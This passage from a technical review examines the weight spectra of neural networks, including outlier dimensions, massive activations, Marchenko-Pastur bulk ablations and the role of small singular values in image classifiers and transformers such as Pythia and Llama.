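Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight models, using 50,000 text fragments. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median size across the fragments was in the top 1% of all activations in that layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand. They then set the outlier dimensions to zero and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly.

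| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In the first five models, the outlier dimensions raise the scores of frequent tokens. These models predicted a wider range of tokens without the outlier dimensions. With only those dimensions left, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments.

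The mechanism works like a constant bias. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying the last activation vector by that token's vector in the output matrix. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions contribute about as much to the scores of the most favoured tokens as the other 5,084 coordinates combined. The outlier dimensions favour "the" even when the model correctly predicts "States", because the other coordinates raise the score of "States" enough to outweigh the bias.

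This bias is partly visible in the weights. Macocco and colleagues computed the SVD of the last down-projection matrix and marked the entries of each singular vector that were more than three standard deviations from the mean. In Pythia-12B, 25 of the 43 marked entries in the second singular vector were outlier dimensions, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. For some of the strongest weight directions, then, the network plausibly learned to push a few coordinates to large values, which favour common words.

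The bias developed gradually in Pythia-12B. At training step 500, the model already over-predicted common words but had only one outlier dimension. By step 3,000 it had 22, and zeroing them began to reduce accuracy at about this point. The outlier dimensions in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B contribute almost nothing to the scores of the tokens they favour, so not every outlier dimension contributes to this bias.

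### How weights produce massive activations

Massive activations come from specific layers. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, found these layers by approximating each one with a single matrix. The approximation suits the first token in particular, because it can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a fixed linear function of its normalized vector. In LLaMA-2-7B, the massive activations develop as follows:

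1. Before the feedforward part of layer 2, the first token's vector has a large component along one direction. This is the leading right singular vector of the matrix that approximates the feedforward part.
2. The feedforward part amplifies this component enormously. The average length of first-token vectors rises from 3.5 to 932. When Wang and colleagues fed in the other right singular vectors, none of them produced such a jump.
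3. The resulting vector points within about 6 degrees of the leading left singular vector of the matrix for the whole layer.
4. Layers 3 to 30 barely change the vector because each block only adds to the residual stream.
5. Layer 31 adds a vector of similar size in the opposite direction, which cancels it.

The same steps apply to some punctuation, such as the first full stop in a text. The direction hardly depends on the text and stays stable during fine-tuning, so Wang and colleagues could use it to tell whether one model derives from another.

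The singular vectors in this account belong to approximations of whole layers or feedforward parts, not to a stored weight matrix, so a search for spikes in individual matrices could miss the mechanism. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why. LLaMA-style models have a gate-projection matrix, and for the inputs in question, the nonlinearity applied to its output has almost no effect. Each output coordinate is therefore a sum of products of two linear functions of the input. For the coordinates that carry massive activations, a single term dominates this sum:

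output ≈ λ(s·h)²,

where h is the normalized input, s is a unit vector and λ is a large constant. Doubling the component of h along s quadruples the output. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so one input direction triggers them all.

The constant λ depends on all three matrices. If one neuron's gate-projection row, up-projection row and down-projection entry are each five times their typical size, and the two rows are parallel, the product is 125 times its typical size, a much larger departure than in any single matrix.

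An and colleagues found that massive activations change the queries and keys in the following layers so that other tokens attend strongly to the affected token. This token's value vector is small, so attending to it adds little information. They think this helps because the softmax function makes each token's attention weights add up to one, even when a head has nothing useful to add. The head can then put most of its attention on the affected token, which reduces the head's output in a way that depends on the context.

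### Artefacts or useful mechanisms

If massive activations are useful in this way, a network that can scale down its attention output directly should not need them. An and colleagues tested this by training five versions of GPT-2, each with a different attention formula. Neither a fixed bias nor a context-dependent bias prevented the extreme values. They disappeared only in the two versions that had another way of scaling the attention output. One of these, which computes an explicit scaling factor from the input, reached a perplexity of 26.95, compared with 27.24 for the standard model.

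Sun and colleagues consider the link between massive activations and attention sinks a side effect of architecture. Most transformers normalize the input to each block but not the residual stream, so an extreme value added early can persist through dozens of layers. Normalizing a token's vector that contains such a value makes the vector nearly constant, and later attention heads can use it to form a sink. Changing the normalization can suppress massive activations while leaving the sinks intact. According to Sun and colleagues, models can predict text just as well without either one.

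Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues for the opposite view. If massive activations exist because the residual stream has to serve as both workspace and final answer, separating these roles should remove them. Vemula built models with a workspace D, which every block can change, and a protected channel C, from which the model reads its prediction. After each step,

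C_new = C_old + cP(D),

where c is a learned gate and P is a learned map. Vemula trained one model of each type at 160 million and 290 million parameters. The table gives the results for the larger models. The size ratio compares the coordinate with the largest average activation to the median coordinate. The start-token ratio compares the dominant coordinate's size on the first token with its average size over all tokens.

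| Model | Size ratio | Start-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Protected channel | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected channel, with a stronger penalty on writing to it | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The outlier reappeared in the protected channel, smaller than in the standard model but more specific to the first token. Vemula concludes that the network needs it. However, P starts as the identity map, so the model at first copies part of D into C. The dominant coordinate is the same in both, as copying would produce. The standard model's outlier was also no larger on the first token than elsewhere, so the protected channel did not recreate the same feature. Models of the same size had similar perplexity, and the experiment did not test removing the outlier.

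The two views conflict less if we separate what the outliers do from how they do it. The experiments of An and colleagues suggest that networks benefit from being able to scale down attention, and that extreme activations are one way to do this. Kim and colleagues describe a related design, a learned gate after attention, which in earlier work reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Production-scale models such as Qwen3-Next already use this gate, so large models probably don't need strong sinks, but they may still need other kinds of outliers.

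Removing massive activations from a trained model does much more damage. When Wang and colleagues deleted the triggering component before the feedforward part of layer 2 in LLaMA-2-7B, the massive activations disappeared, but the model produced random text because the other layers had been trained with these activations and nothing replaced them.

Keeping the outliers, however, makes it harder to store a model with fewer bits per number, because a few extreme values stretch the range that the available steps have to cover, and ordinary values lose precision. With 8-bit weights, the perplexity of An and colleagues' standard GPT-2 rose from 27.24 to 93.44, while that of the version with explicit scaling rose only from 26.95 to 29.22. For a model that is already trained, it is safer to keep higher precision in the few places where the extreme values arise. When Wang and colleagues converted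 both the weights and the activations of LLaMA-3-8B to 8 bits, perplexity rose from 6.22 to 63.31. It fell to 10.86 when they kept the down-projections at higher precision in only the layers that create and cancel the massive activations.

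## Removing the bulk to see whether the network needs it

The tests so far examine only the weights, while ablation measures whether the network uses them. Some image classifiers keep their full accuracy when researchers remove most of the bulk, but others fall to chance accuracy when researchers delete weights that are random by construction.

### Choosing the cut

Ablation studies differ in five choices, which makes their results hard to compare:

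- Which singular values to remove. Working upward from the smallest gives a curve of accuracy against the share removed. Removing one group at a time locates the sensitive parts of the spectrum. Removing everything below the MP edge tests the split between bulk and outliers.
- In which matrices. Harmless cuts can be harmful in combination. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, found many layers in a deep image classifier that they could reset to their initial weights one at a time with little effect. Resetting all of these layers together did not work well.
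- In what order. A cut in one layer changes the inputs of the next, so the best cut for each layer depends on the others.
- On which measure. Training accuracy, test accuracy and loss can move in different directions, and a cut that leaves one task intact may ruin another.
- With or without retraining. Without it, the experiment measures what the finished network uses. With it, the experiment measures what the network can learn to do without.

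Removing a fifth of the singular values rarely removes a fifth of the matrix's total squared size. For pure noise, the MP law gives the following shares.

| Noise matrix | Smallest 20% | Smallest half | Largest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 by 1,024 | 8% | 29% | 36% |
| Square | 0.7% | 11% | 54% |

### Controls

Any large enough deletion harms a network, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the bulk contains anything special. One control is to delete singular values elsewhere in the spectrum whose squares have the same sum. In the 4,096 by 1,024 noise matrix, the squares of the smallest 205 singular values add up to about as much as the squares of the largest 39. Comparing the deletion of 205 small values with the deletion of 205 large ones would mostly measure the difference in size.

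Another control replaces the bulk with fresh noise of the same variance:

1. Split W into its outliers and its bulk.
2. Draw a random matrix with independent entries, and remove its components along the outliers' singular vectors on both sides, so that the outliers stay as they were.
3. Scale the random matrix to the same total squared size as the bulk.
4. Put it in place of the bulk, measure the accuracy, and repeat with several draws.

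Together with plain zeroing, this distinguishes a network that needs some noise from one that needs this noise.

| Zeroing the bulk | Replacing it with fresh noise | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | No harm | The network does not need the bulk |
| Harm | No harm | The network needs noise of this size, but any draw will do |
| Harm | Harm | The network depends on this particular bulk |
| No harm | Harm | The network does not need the bulk, but new noise disrupts it |

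A network could need some noise simply because noise contributes to the size of a layer's output. In the example matrix, the bulk stretches a typical input by a factor of 1.28. Without the bulk, the weights contribute almost nothing to the output for inputs unrelated to the outliers, so the layer's biases mostly determine it. Replacing the bulk with fresh noise restores the usual output size.

The remaining control is to make the same cut in the initial weights and then train the network. If the network reaches its usual accuracy, the task does not require the removed directions, and any dependence on them in the original network developed during training.

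### Image classifiers that do without the bulk

The best evidence that a network doesn't need its bulk comes from the 2022 study in which Staats and colleagues located the boundary between random and learned singular vectors. Without retraining, they set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, in MLP1024, miniAlexNet, AlexNet and VGG19. In all four networks, accuracy depended only on the largest singular values and their vectors. In one convolutional layer of miniAlexNet, training accuracy stayed steady until they had removed about 90% of the singular values.

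Size alone does not explain this tolerance, since the smallest 90% of singular values would account for more than two thirds of the sum of squares even in a square noise matrix. If zeroing these values does no harm, the trained network does not need them or a replacement for the task tested. The result is narrower for AlexNet and VGG19, because Staats and colleagues removed values from only one fully connected layer in each. Accuracy also depends only on the top answer, so removing values could change a network's confidence without changing its accuracy.

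The result did not carry over to vision transformers. In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (2025), Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues began by assuming that singular values below the edge are probably noise. In the vision transformer they studied, 89% of the singular values lay below the edge on average. But removing small singular values "significantly degraded" the network, so they dropped this step from their method.

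In their 2026 follow-up, Berlyand and colleagues compared pruning based on the MP edge with magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights. They pruned ViT-B/16, which had an initial accuracy of 85.1%, in rounds and fine-tuned it briefly after each one.

| Weights removed | Magnitude pruning | Pruning below the MP edge |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| 50% | 81.7% | 82.6% |
| 70% | 67.4% | 71.5% |

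The edge helps choose which weights to remove, especially at high pruning levels, but the network still loses accuracy. Berlyand and colleagues call using the edge directly "too coarse" for modern vision transformers. Another of their methods restores some weights after pruning and keeps 77.9% accuracy with 70% of the weights removed. Because the networks are fine-tuned, all these figures measure what the network can recover rather than what the original network used.

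### Mislabelled examples in the intermediate singular values

The label-noise experiments by Staats and colleagues show why the choice of measure matters. Shuffling 40% of the labels mislabeled about 36% of the images, because a shuffled label is still right one time in ten. Memorizing the wrong labels lowered MLP1024's test accuracy from 57.0% to 40.6%.

When Staats and colleagues removed singular values from these networks, training accuracy fell much earlier than in networks trained on correct labels. The difference was largest in the convolutional layer of miniAlexNet. With completely random labels, training accuracy dropped sharply once more than 30% of the singular values were removed, compared with about 90% for correct labels. The network therefore needed a large middle part of the spectrum to reproduce the memorized labels, even though the singular vectors there pass the Porter–Thomas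 test.

Removing the memorized part can improve the network. With 40% label noise, zeroing about 90% of the singular values in all hidden layers of MLP1024 raised test accuracy by up to 2.5%. This overstates the gain somewhat, because the cutoff was chosen by its test accuracy. Staats and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks at each noise level and chose the cutoffs on a separate set of 2,000 images. The average gain still grew with the amount of label noise, and filters that also shift the remaining singular values did better than zeroing alone.

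Staats and colleagues trained a second set of MLP1024 networks for 500 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 100, continuing long after training accuracy had reached 100%. Removing singular values from these networks did not improve test accuracy, which fell earlier than in the networks trained for 100 epochs. The researchers suggest that the general rule and the memorized labels had become mixed across the spectrum, so no single cutoff could separate them.

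Memorizing labels can produce singular values outside the bulk. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) compares two networks trained on MNIST, one with real labels and one with shuffled labels. Both fit more than 99% of their training examples. In the 784 by 512 input layer, 6.4% of the singular values were outliers with real labels and 76% with shuffled labels, so the MP bulk largely disappeared in the second network. A statistic based on the gaps between neighbouring singular values was 0.53 in both networks, the same as before training.

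Rank alone is not a reliable sign of memorization, because the evidence is mixed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that training on random labels produces weight matrices of higher rank than training on true labels. In the MNIST comparison, however, the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the matrix's strength is spread across, was lower with shuffled labels (0.47 of the maximum) than with true labels (0.61).

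### Lazy and frozen networks

Two experiments in the appendix of *Small Singular Values Matter* provide evidence against treating the bulk as dispensable. In one, Staats and colleagues trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on CIFAR-10, once in the usual way and once in the lazy regime, for which they set the output multiplier α to 15. The network reached 53% test accuracy with the usual training and 44% with lazy training.

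They then removed singular values from the three matrices that have 512 of them. Removing the smallest 20% hardly affected the usual network but significantly reduced the lazy network's accuracy. The lazy network remained more fragile up to 90%, where both networks' accuracy was close to chance.

The cut removes little from the two square matrices. If these matrices are close to pure noise, as lazy learning implies, the removed singular values account for about 0.7% of each matrix's squared size. In the 3,072 by 512 input matrix, the removed values account for about 10%.

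Part of this fragility may come from α rather than from anything specific to the bulk. To rate one class 19 times as likely as another, the usual network needs a gap of about 2.9 between their outputs. The lazy network multiplies its outputs by α = 15, so it needs a gap of only about 0.2 before the multiplication. If a cut shifts that gap by 0.3 in the wrong direction, it reverses the lazy network's answer but not the usual network's. Random changes with the same squared norm as the cut might therefore do similar damage, which a control could check.

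In the other experiment, Staats and colleagues made sure that some of the weights contained nothing learned. They trained two networks with hidden layers of 512, 512, 256 and 256 neurons, but in one of them they froze the first two weight matrices at their random initial values and trained only the rest. The fully trained network reached 53.5% and the partly frozen one 46%.

They then removed singular values from the first two matrices of each network until the sum of those values had dropped by 80%. The fully trained network kept 50% accuracy, while the partly frozen one fell to chance.

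The comparison is not perfectly even. If the cut starts from the smallest values, the frozen matrices lose 70 to 75% of their squared size, while a trained matrix with large outliers loses a smaller share because a few strong directions make up the 20% that remains. Even so, the network could not work without the parts removed from the frozen matrices, which contained nothing learned from the data. Weights that are random in origin or statistics are therefore not necessarily unused by the rest of the network, or vice versa.

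### How later layers come to depend on random weights

A random layer turns an image into a fixed set of random features, which still contain information about the image. The later layers learn to extract that information from this particular set, so changing the random layer after training gives them features they were not trained to use.

A linear example makes the dependence exact. Suppose that a frozen random square matrix A feeds into a trained matrix B, and that the task requires BA to equal a target matrix T. The solution is B = TA⁻¹. Let νᵢ be one of A's singular values, with left and right singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ. Setting it to zero deletes νᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ from A, and the product BA loses

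B(νᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ) = Tvᵢvᵢᵀ.

The singular value cancels because B amplifies the direction uᵢ by 1/νᵢ, so the damage to the network depends only on how much the task relies on the input direction vᵢ. If A's directions are unrelated to the task, deleting the smallest 20% of A's singular values removes about 20% of the squared size of T, even though those values account for only 0.7% of the squared size of A.

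Fresh noise would do even more damage here, because B would amplify it by the same large factors. Gradient descent is slow to fit the directions with the smallest singular values, so a real network probably relies on them less than this solution does. When A can learn too, training can strengthen the input directions that the task needs, and the later layers then rely less on the weak ones. This may explain why the fully trained network still worked after the cut.

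Zhang and colleagues tested on whole layers whether a network needs its specific random values or only values from the same distribution. They trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST, then replaced one layer's weights with either their initial values or a fresh draw from the same distribution. Without retraining, a fresh draw in any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Restoring the initial values was harmless in every layer except the first. Both replacements are equally random, but the other layers had trained alongside only the initial values.

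Not every network depends on its particular random weights, however. Zhang and colleagues found that, in the residual networks they tested, blocks that tolerated being reset to their initial weights also tolerated fresh random ones. They suggest that the shortcut around each block carries most of the signal. Transformers have a similar shortcut in the residual stream, so some of their blocks may also tolerate fresh noise.

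*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) draws new Gaussian weights for each layer while keeping the covariance that training produced, corrects for the mismatch between layers, and aligns the classifier with the new features. A wide network with seven hidden layers reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, 85% with the redrawn weights, and 89% after retraining the classifier. Its particular random weights were therefore mostly replaceable, as long as the learned covariance remained and the classifier matched the new features. The approximation was poor for narrower networks.

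### Partial controls in transformers

Some 2025 and 2026 studies of language models use parts of this design, but none appears to replace the bulk with fresh noise of the same variance while keeping the outliers, or to repeat the cut at initialization.

*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* comes closest to testing the bulk itself. It removes randomly chosen singular values below its cutoff from attention matrices, without retraining. The cutoff is too low for counting outliers, but it is acceptable here because every singular value below it is also below a correctly computed edge. In HellaSwag, one of the two tests in the table, the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short text.

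| Model and matrices | Singular values removed | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B, all attention matrices | 27% | 76.1% → 75.4% | 35.2% → 29.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, all attention matrices | 27% | 76.0% → 73.7% | 45.8% → 35.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, attention-output | 36% | 82.1% → 78.9% | 66.0% → 60.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value | 21% | 82.1% → 64.9% | 66.0% → 25.4% |

Removing the bulk from LLaMA-1-7B barely changes its HellaSwag score but lowers its MMLU score by six points. Removing the bulk from LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices lowers its MMLU score to chance. That model still scores 77.9% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, so it may have lost the ability to choose among MMLU's answer options rather than the knowledge MMLU tests.

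The study removes as many values as there are outliers, but it does not match their squared size. According to its figures, the removed part held about 15% of the total squared size in the value matrices and 8% in the attention-output matrices, so size may explain some of the difference. Each result also comes from a single random subset.

In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) used stronger controls, but mainly to test the top of the spectrum. They deleted the largest 1% of singular values from the query and key matrices in selected layers, or two directions in a head with 128. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the average score on five reasoning benchmarks from 57.9% to 35.1%. Changes with the same singular values but random directions lowered it only to 54.8%, so the size of the change does not explain the damage. They also deleted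 the lower half of the spectrum, but saw a small gain only when they enlarged the remaining singular values to compensate, and they do not count this as a benefit of the deletion.

The directions with the smallest singular values can also matter more than their size suggests. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) replaced the part of the last activation vector along the smallest 5% of the unembedding matrix's singular directions with its average, and compared this with random changes of equal length.

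In ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, the changes along the smallest singular directions moved the token scores less than the random changes did, but affected the prediction several times as much on average. These directions often separate the few most likely tokens, while the singular value reflects the spread over the whole vocabulary. Deleting the smallest directions also raised the loss more than deleting random ones. The comparison rules out the size of the change as the reason these directions matter, but it does not test whether they look random.

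## Why small singular values can matter in transformers

The claim that small singular values matter can mean that the network depends on singular values in the lower part of the bulk, where the spectrum looks like noise. The image classifier with frozen random layers supports this. The claim can also mean that the network depends on singular values below the bulk's lower edge, where pure noise has none. The main evidence for that is Staats and colleagues' study of BERT, Pythia-410m and Llama-3.1-8B, published at NeurIPS 2025.

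The shape of a matrix limits which claims an experiment can test. In a square matrix, the bulk reaches down to zero, so even the smallest singular values lie inside it.

| Model | Square matrices | Rectangular matrices |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | query, key, value, attention-output (768 by 768) | up- and down-projection (3,072 by 768) |
| Pythia-410m | query, key, value, attention-output (1,024 by 1,024) | up- and down-projection (4,096 by 1,024) |
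| Llama-3.1-8B | query, attention-output (4,096 by 4,096) | key, value (4,096 by 1,024); gate-, up- and down-projection (14,336 by 4,096) |

In all the rectangular matrices, the MP law puts the lower edge at 30 to 33% of the upper edge, which leaves plenty of room for outliers below it. Adding an independent component to the noise cannot produce a lower outlier, so a real one suggests that training changed the matrix in a way that depends on its existing weights.

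A lower outlier also means something different in each feedforward matrix. The up-projection has more outputs than inputs, and its smallest singular value belongs to the input direction it responds to least. The down-projection has more inputs than outputs, so most of its input directions produce no output. Its smallest singular value belongs to the output direction it writes to least.

### Which matrices depart from the baseline

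Staats and colleagues posted the first version of the study in October 2024, with BERT as the main example. Their February 2025 revision compares block 10 of Pythia with block 10 of Llama.

| Matrix | Pythia, block 10 | Llama, block 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Query | upper outliers | upper outliers |
| Key, value | upper outliers | upper and lower outliers |
| Attention-output | no significant outliers | no significant outliers |
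| Gate-projection | (none in this model) | upper and lower outliers |
| Up-projection | upper and lower outliers | upper and lower outliers |
| Down-projection | upper and lower outliers | no lower outliers |

Staats and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that Llama's down-projection differs because it follows a gated unit, which may make some of its weights redundant.

The paper describes the patterns as consistent across all blocks of all three models, but its appendix shows exceptions. In block 15 of Pythia, the top singular vectors of the attention-output matrix match directions in the data, while the down-projection's singular vectors with the smallest singular values don't. The October 2024 version reported very few outliers in Llama's value matrices, based on spectra averaged over blocks, but the February version counts them among the matrices with clear outliers. The averaging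 may have hidden some of the outliers.

The lower outliers need a further check because the study draws the MP curve using the empirical variance of each trained matrix, which overestimates σ. In the 4,096 by 1,024 example with 20 learned components, this error would make about 40 ordinary noise singular values look like lower outliers. Pythia's up-projection has the same shape and also has upper outliers, so some of its lower outliers could result from this overestimate. Estimating σ from the middle of the spectrum would show whether they do.

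A real lower outlier can still have a simple cause, such as one short column. The smallest singular value of a matrix is never larger than the length of its shortest column. If the length of one column in the example matrix shrinks from 1.28 to 0.3, a lower outlier appears, and a norm-matched baseline would have the same one. A column could be this short because its input coordinate has unusually large values and the model compensates with small weights.

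### Comparing singular vectors with the data

The stronger evidence that training shaped the small singular values comes from the corresponding singular vectors. Staats and colleagues measured each right singular vector's largest overlap with any eigenvector of the input covariance matrix. In BERT's up-projection, some of these overlaps exceeded 0.5. For a random matrix, the expected overlap is about 0.12, and the highest of the 768 would be about 0.18.

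The chance level falls as the number of inputs grows. It is about 0.11 for the 1,024 inputs of Pythia's up-projection, 0.06 for the 4,096 inputs of its down-projection, and 0.03 for the 14,336 inputs of Llama's down-projection. An overlap of 0.15 would therefore be only slightly above chance in Pythia's up-projection but about five times the chance level in Llama's down-projection.

In block 10 of both models, the overlap was high mostly where the spectrum departed from the MP law, at both the lower and upper ends. Because two different measurements agree, it is less likely that the fitted σ produced all the lower outliers.

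However, the overlap measure treats all eigenvectors alike, whether the inputs vary a lot along them or hardly at all. Each of these cases could produce a lower outlier:

- If the inputs vary strongly along a direction, the gradient of the weights is large there, because each example's gradient is an output-side vector multiplied by the input. Training can then change the response to that direction a lot, and sometimes the best change is to weaken it.
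- If the inputs hardly vary along a direction, the gradient there is close to zero and only weight decay acts on it. The response shrinks towards zero while updates keep other directions strong. The resulting singular vector would match an eigenvector too, but deleting it would do no harm.

Reporting the eigenvalue of the best-matching eigenvector alongside the overlap would separate these cases.

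A match also doesn't show what kind of information a direction carries. In the October 2024 version, Staats and colleagues found very large outlier eigenvalues in the covariance matrices of BERT's inputs and attributed them mostly to the encoding of token positions, which is present in every text. A singular vector that matches one of the corresponding eigenvectors may have little to do with word meaning.

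### When the small end changes during training

EleutherAI released many checkpoints from Pythia's training, so Staats and colleagues could follow the overlap in block 10 over time. There was no overlap at the start, when the weights were random. After 1,000 updates, the top singular vectors of every matrix type had begun to match directions in the data.

From then on, the overlap grew in the query, key and value matrices, but the attention-output matrix lost most of what it had gained. At the small end of the spectrum, a clear overlap emerged in the down-projection only later in training, and the overlap in the up-projection grew sharply.

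The attention-output matrix's spectrum is harder to interpret because the matrix loses its overlap. Staats and colleagues conclude that this matrix stays close to its random starting point. But in block 10 it had matched the data after 1,000 updates, so training must have changed it even though it later resembled noise.

The late changes in the small singular values fit the idea that their directions hold refinements learned after the main patterns. They would also fit the weight-decay explanation, since decay takes many steps to shrink a singular value noticeably. Only a test of the network's behaviour can distinguish the two explanations.

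### Removing one decile at a time

Staats and colleagues ran such a test on Pythia. They divided the singular values of each matrix into deciles by size, then set one decile to zero in every matrix of one type, across all blocks. Without retraining the model, they measured the increase in perplexity on BookCorpus, a collection of books.

Removing the largest decile of singular values did substantial damage in every matrix type. In the query, key and value matrices, the damage decreased further down the spectrum. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall, and only a few of their singular values had a significant effect.

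The up- and down-projections were the exception. Removing the smallest decile of their singular values raised perplexity more than removing a decile from the middle of the spectrum. In a noise matrix of this shape, the smallest decile holds about 3% of the sum of squared singular values and a middle decile about 9%, so the smaller deletion did more damage. This makes the result stronger than most ablation results, where the more harmful cut is usually also the larger one. It also counts against the idea that weight decay merely left some unused directions behind.

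However, the result does not isolate the lower outliers, because a decile of Pythia's up-projection contains about 102 singular values, some of which may lie inside the bulk. Removing the values below a properly fitted edge, then the same number just above it, would test the second claim directly.

The decreasing effect in the query, key and value matrices shows how much matrix shape matters. These matrices are square in Pythia, and the smallest decile of singular values in a square noise matrix holds less than 0.1% of its squared Frobenius norm. Removing that decile may have little effect because the cut is so small, rather than because the directions are unimportant.

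### How a small singular value can carry a large signal

How much a singular value contributes to the output depends on its size and on how much input arrives along its direction. Removing νᵢ changes the layer's output by νᵢuᵢ(vᵢ·x), where uᵢ and vᵢ are its output and input directions and x is the input. Averaged over the data, the squared length of that change is

νᵢ² × (the average of (vᵢ·x)²).

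If the inputs have mean zero, the second factor is their variance along vᵢ. When several singular values are removed together, the squared changes add up because the output directions are perpendicular.

Suppose the inputs to the 4,096 by 1,024 example matrix have variance 100 along one direction and variance 1 along the other 1,023. Before training, the matrix turns a unit vector along the strong direction into an output of length 1.28, the same length as for a typical direction. Training replaces this output with an unrelated vector of length 0.3 and leaves the rest of the matrix unchanged. The smallest singular value falls from 0.64 to about 0.26, and its input-side vector has an overlap of 0.99 with the strong direction.

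| Singular value removed | ν | Input variance along its vector | Mean squared change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 1.92 | about 1 | 3.7 |
| Typical | 1.28 | about 1 | 1.6 |
| Smallest | 0.26 | about 98 | 6.5 |

The smallest singular value contributes more to the output than the largest one. Compressing this matrix by deleting its smallest singular values would therefore remove its most important direction first.

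Inputs this uneven are realistic. The *stable rank* of a set of activations is their total squared size divided by their squared size along their strongest direction. It is about 11 in the example. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) reports that activations in the intermediate layers of deep networks have a stable rank below a small constant, regardless of layer width. Stable rank counts the average activation as well as the variation around it. If the strong direction mostly carries a constant, deleting it shifts the layer's output by about the same amount for every input. That could damage the network badly, but adjusting a bias would repair it.

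The published version of the study by Staats and colleagues adds a linear random-matrix model to explain how small singular values can carry more information than larger ones. The example above shows that this reversal can happen without nonlinearity if the inputs are uneven and training has weakened the response. Whether this happened in Pythia depends on the input variance along the singular vectors with the smallest singular values.

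Compression methods can take a layer's inputs into account. *COALA* (Parkina and Rakhuba, 2025) presents a "context-aware" low-rank approximation method that uses a sample of these inputs to choose what to keep. In the example, this amounts to multiplying the strong input direction by 10, the square root of its variance, before computing the singular values. The response to this direction then has length 3 and produces a singular value near 3.1, well above the bulk edge at 1.92, so the smallest singular value of the original matrix becomes the largest.

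The size of an output change only partly determines how much it harms the model, because later layers respond much more to some output directions than to others. In Xu's experiment on the unembedding matrix, the changes that moved the token scores less had the larger effect on predictions.

### Zeroing a direction that training suppressed

Staats and colleagues suggest that training can weaken some directions relative to others by giving them small singular values in a rectangular matrix. All singular values of such a matrix start well above zero, so lowering one is a real change. But if training lowered a singular value to suppress a direction, setting that value to zero only suppresses the direction further. In the example, training lowered the response from 1.28 to about 0.26, and the ablation removes only the remaining 0.26.

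Removing small singular values should do little harm if the network works better without the corresponding directions. The damage this causes in Pythia therefore suggests that at least some small singular values carry a signal that later layers use. A direction that the network does suppress would look unimportant in the same experiment, even if suppressing it were essential.

A better test is to compare zeroing a small singular value ν with doubling it. Both change the matrix's output by the same amount, in opposite directions, so their effects can be compared without correcting for size. If doubling does much more damage, the network depends on the direction staying weak. If zeroing does much more damage, the network depends on the signal that still gets through. If both do similar damage, ν is probably close to the best value for the trained network.

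Raising ν back to the bulk, instead of zeroing it, would undo more of what training did, but the result would be harder to interpret. In the example, raising ν from 0.26 to 1.28 produces a mean squared change in the output of about 100, compared with 6.5 for zeroing, so the network might fail simply because the change is so large. The experiment would need changes of the same size along random output directions as a control.

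### Before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower task. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They removed one decile of singular values from every matrix except the embeddings, in some runs before fine-tuning and in others after it.

| Order | Removing the largest decile | Removing the smallest decile |
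|---|---|---|
| Remove, then fine-tune | accuracy drops significantly | accuracy stays within the error bars of five runs |
| Fine-tune, then remove | accuracy drops to near random guessing | accuracy drops sharply |

Staats and colleagues report that, after fine-tuning, the smallest decile of singular values can be the third most influential of the ten. They conclude that fine-tuning works largely through the small singular values and that these become important only afterwards.

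The comparison does not establish this, because the timing of the cut also determines whether fine-tuning can compensate for it. Fine-tuning after the cut can repair the damage, either by refilling the deleted directions or by adjusting other layers to work without them, whereas nothing can compensate for a cut made after fine-tuning. The same contrast would appear if fine-tuning had never changed the smallest decile and the new task relied on information already there from pretraining.

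The experiment also provides little evidence about lower outliers. Four of the six weight matrices in each BERT block are square, so the smallest 10% of their singular values lie inside the bulk.

In the October 2024 version, Staats and colleagues also compared BERT's weights before and after fine-tuning. The singular values hardly changed. The randomness p-values of the singular vectors changed slightly, mostly for small and intermediate singular values, which they took as a hint that fine-tuning happens in that part of the spectrum. But small changes to a matrix easily rotate singular vectors in the bulk, where the singular values are closely spaced, so the p-values could shift like this even if fine-tuning favoured no part of the spectrum.

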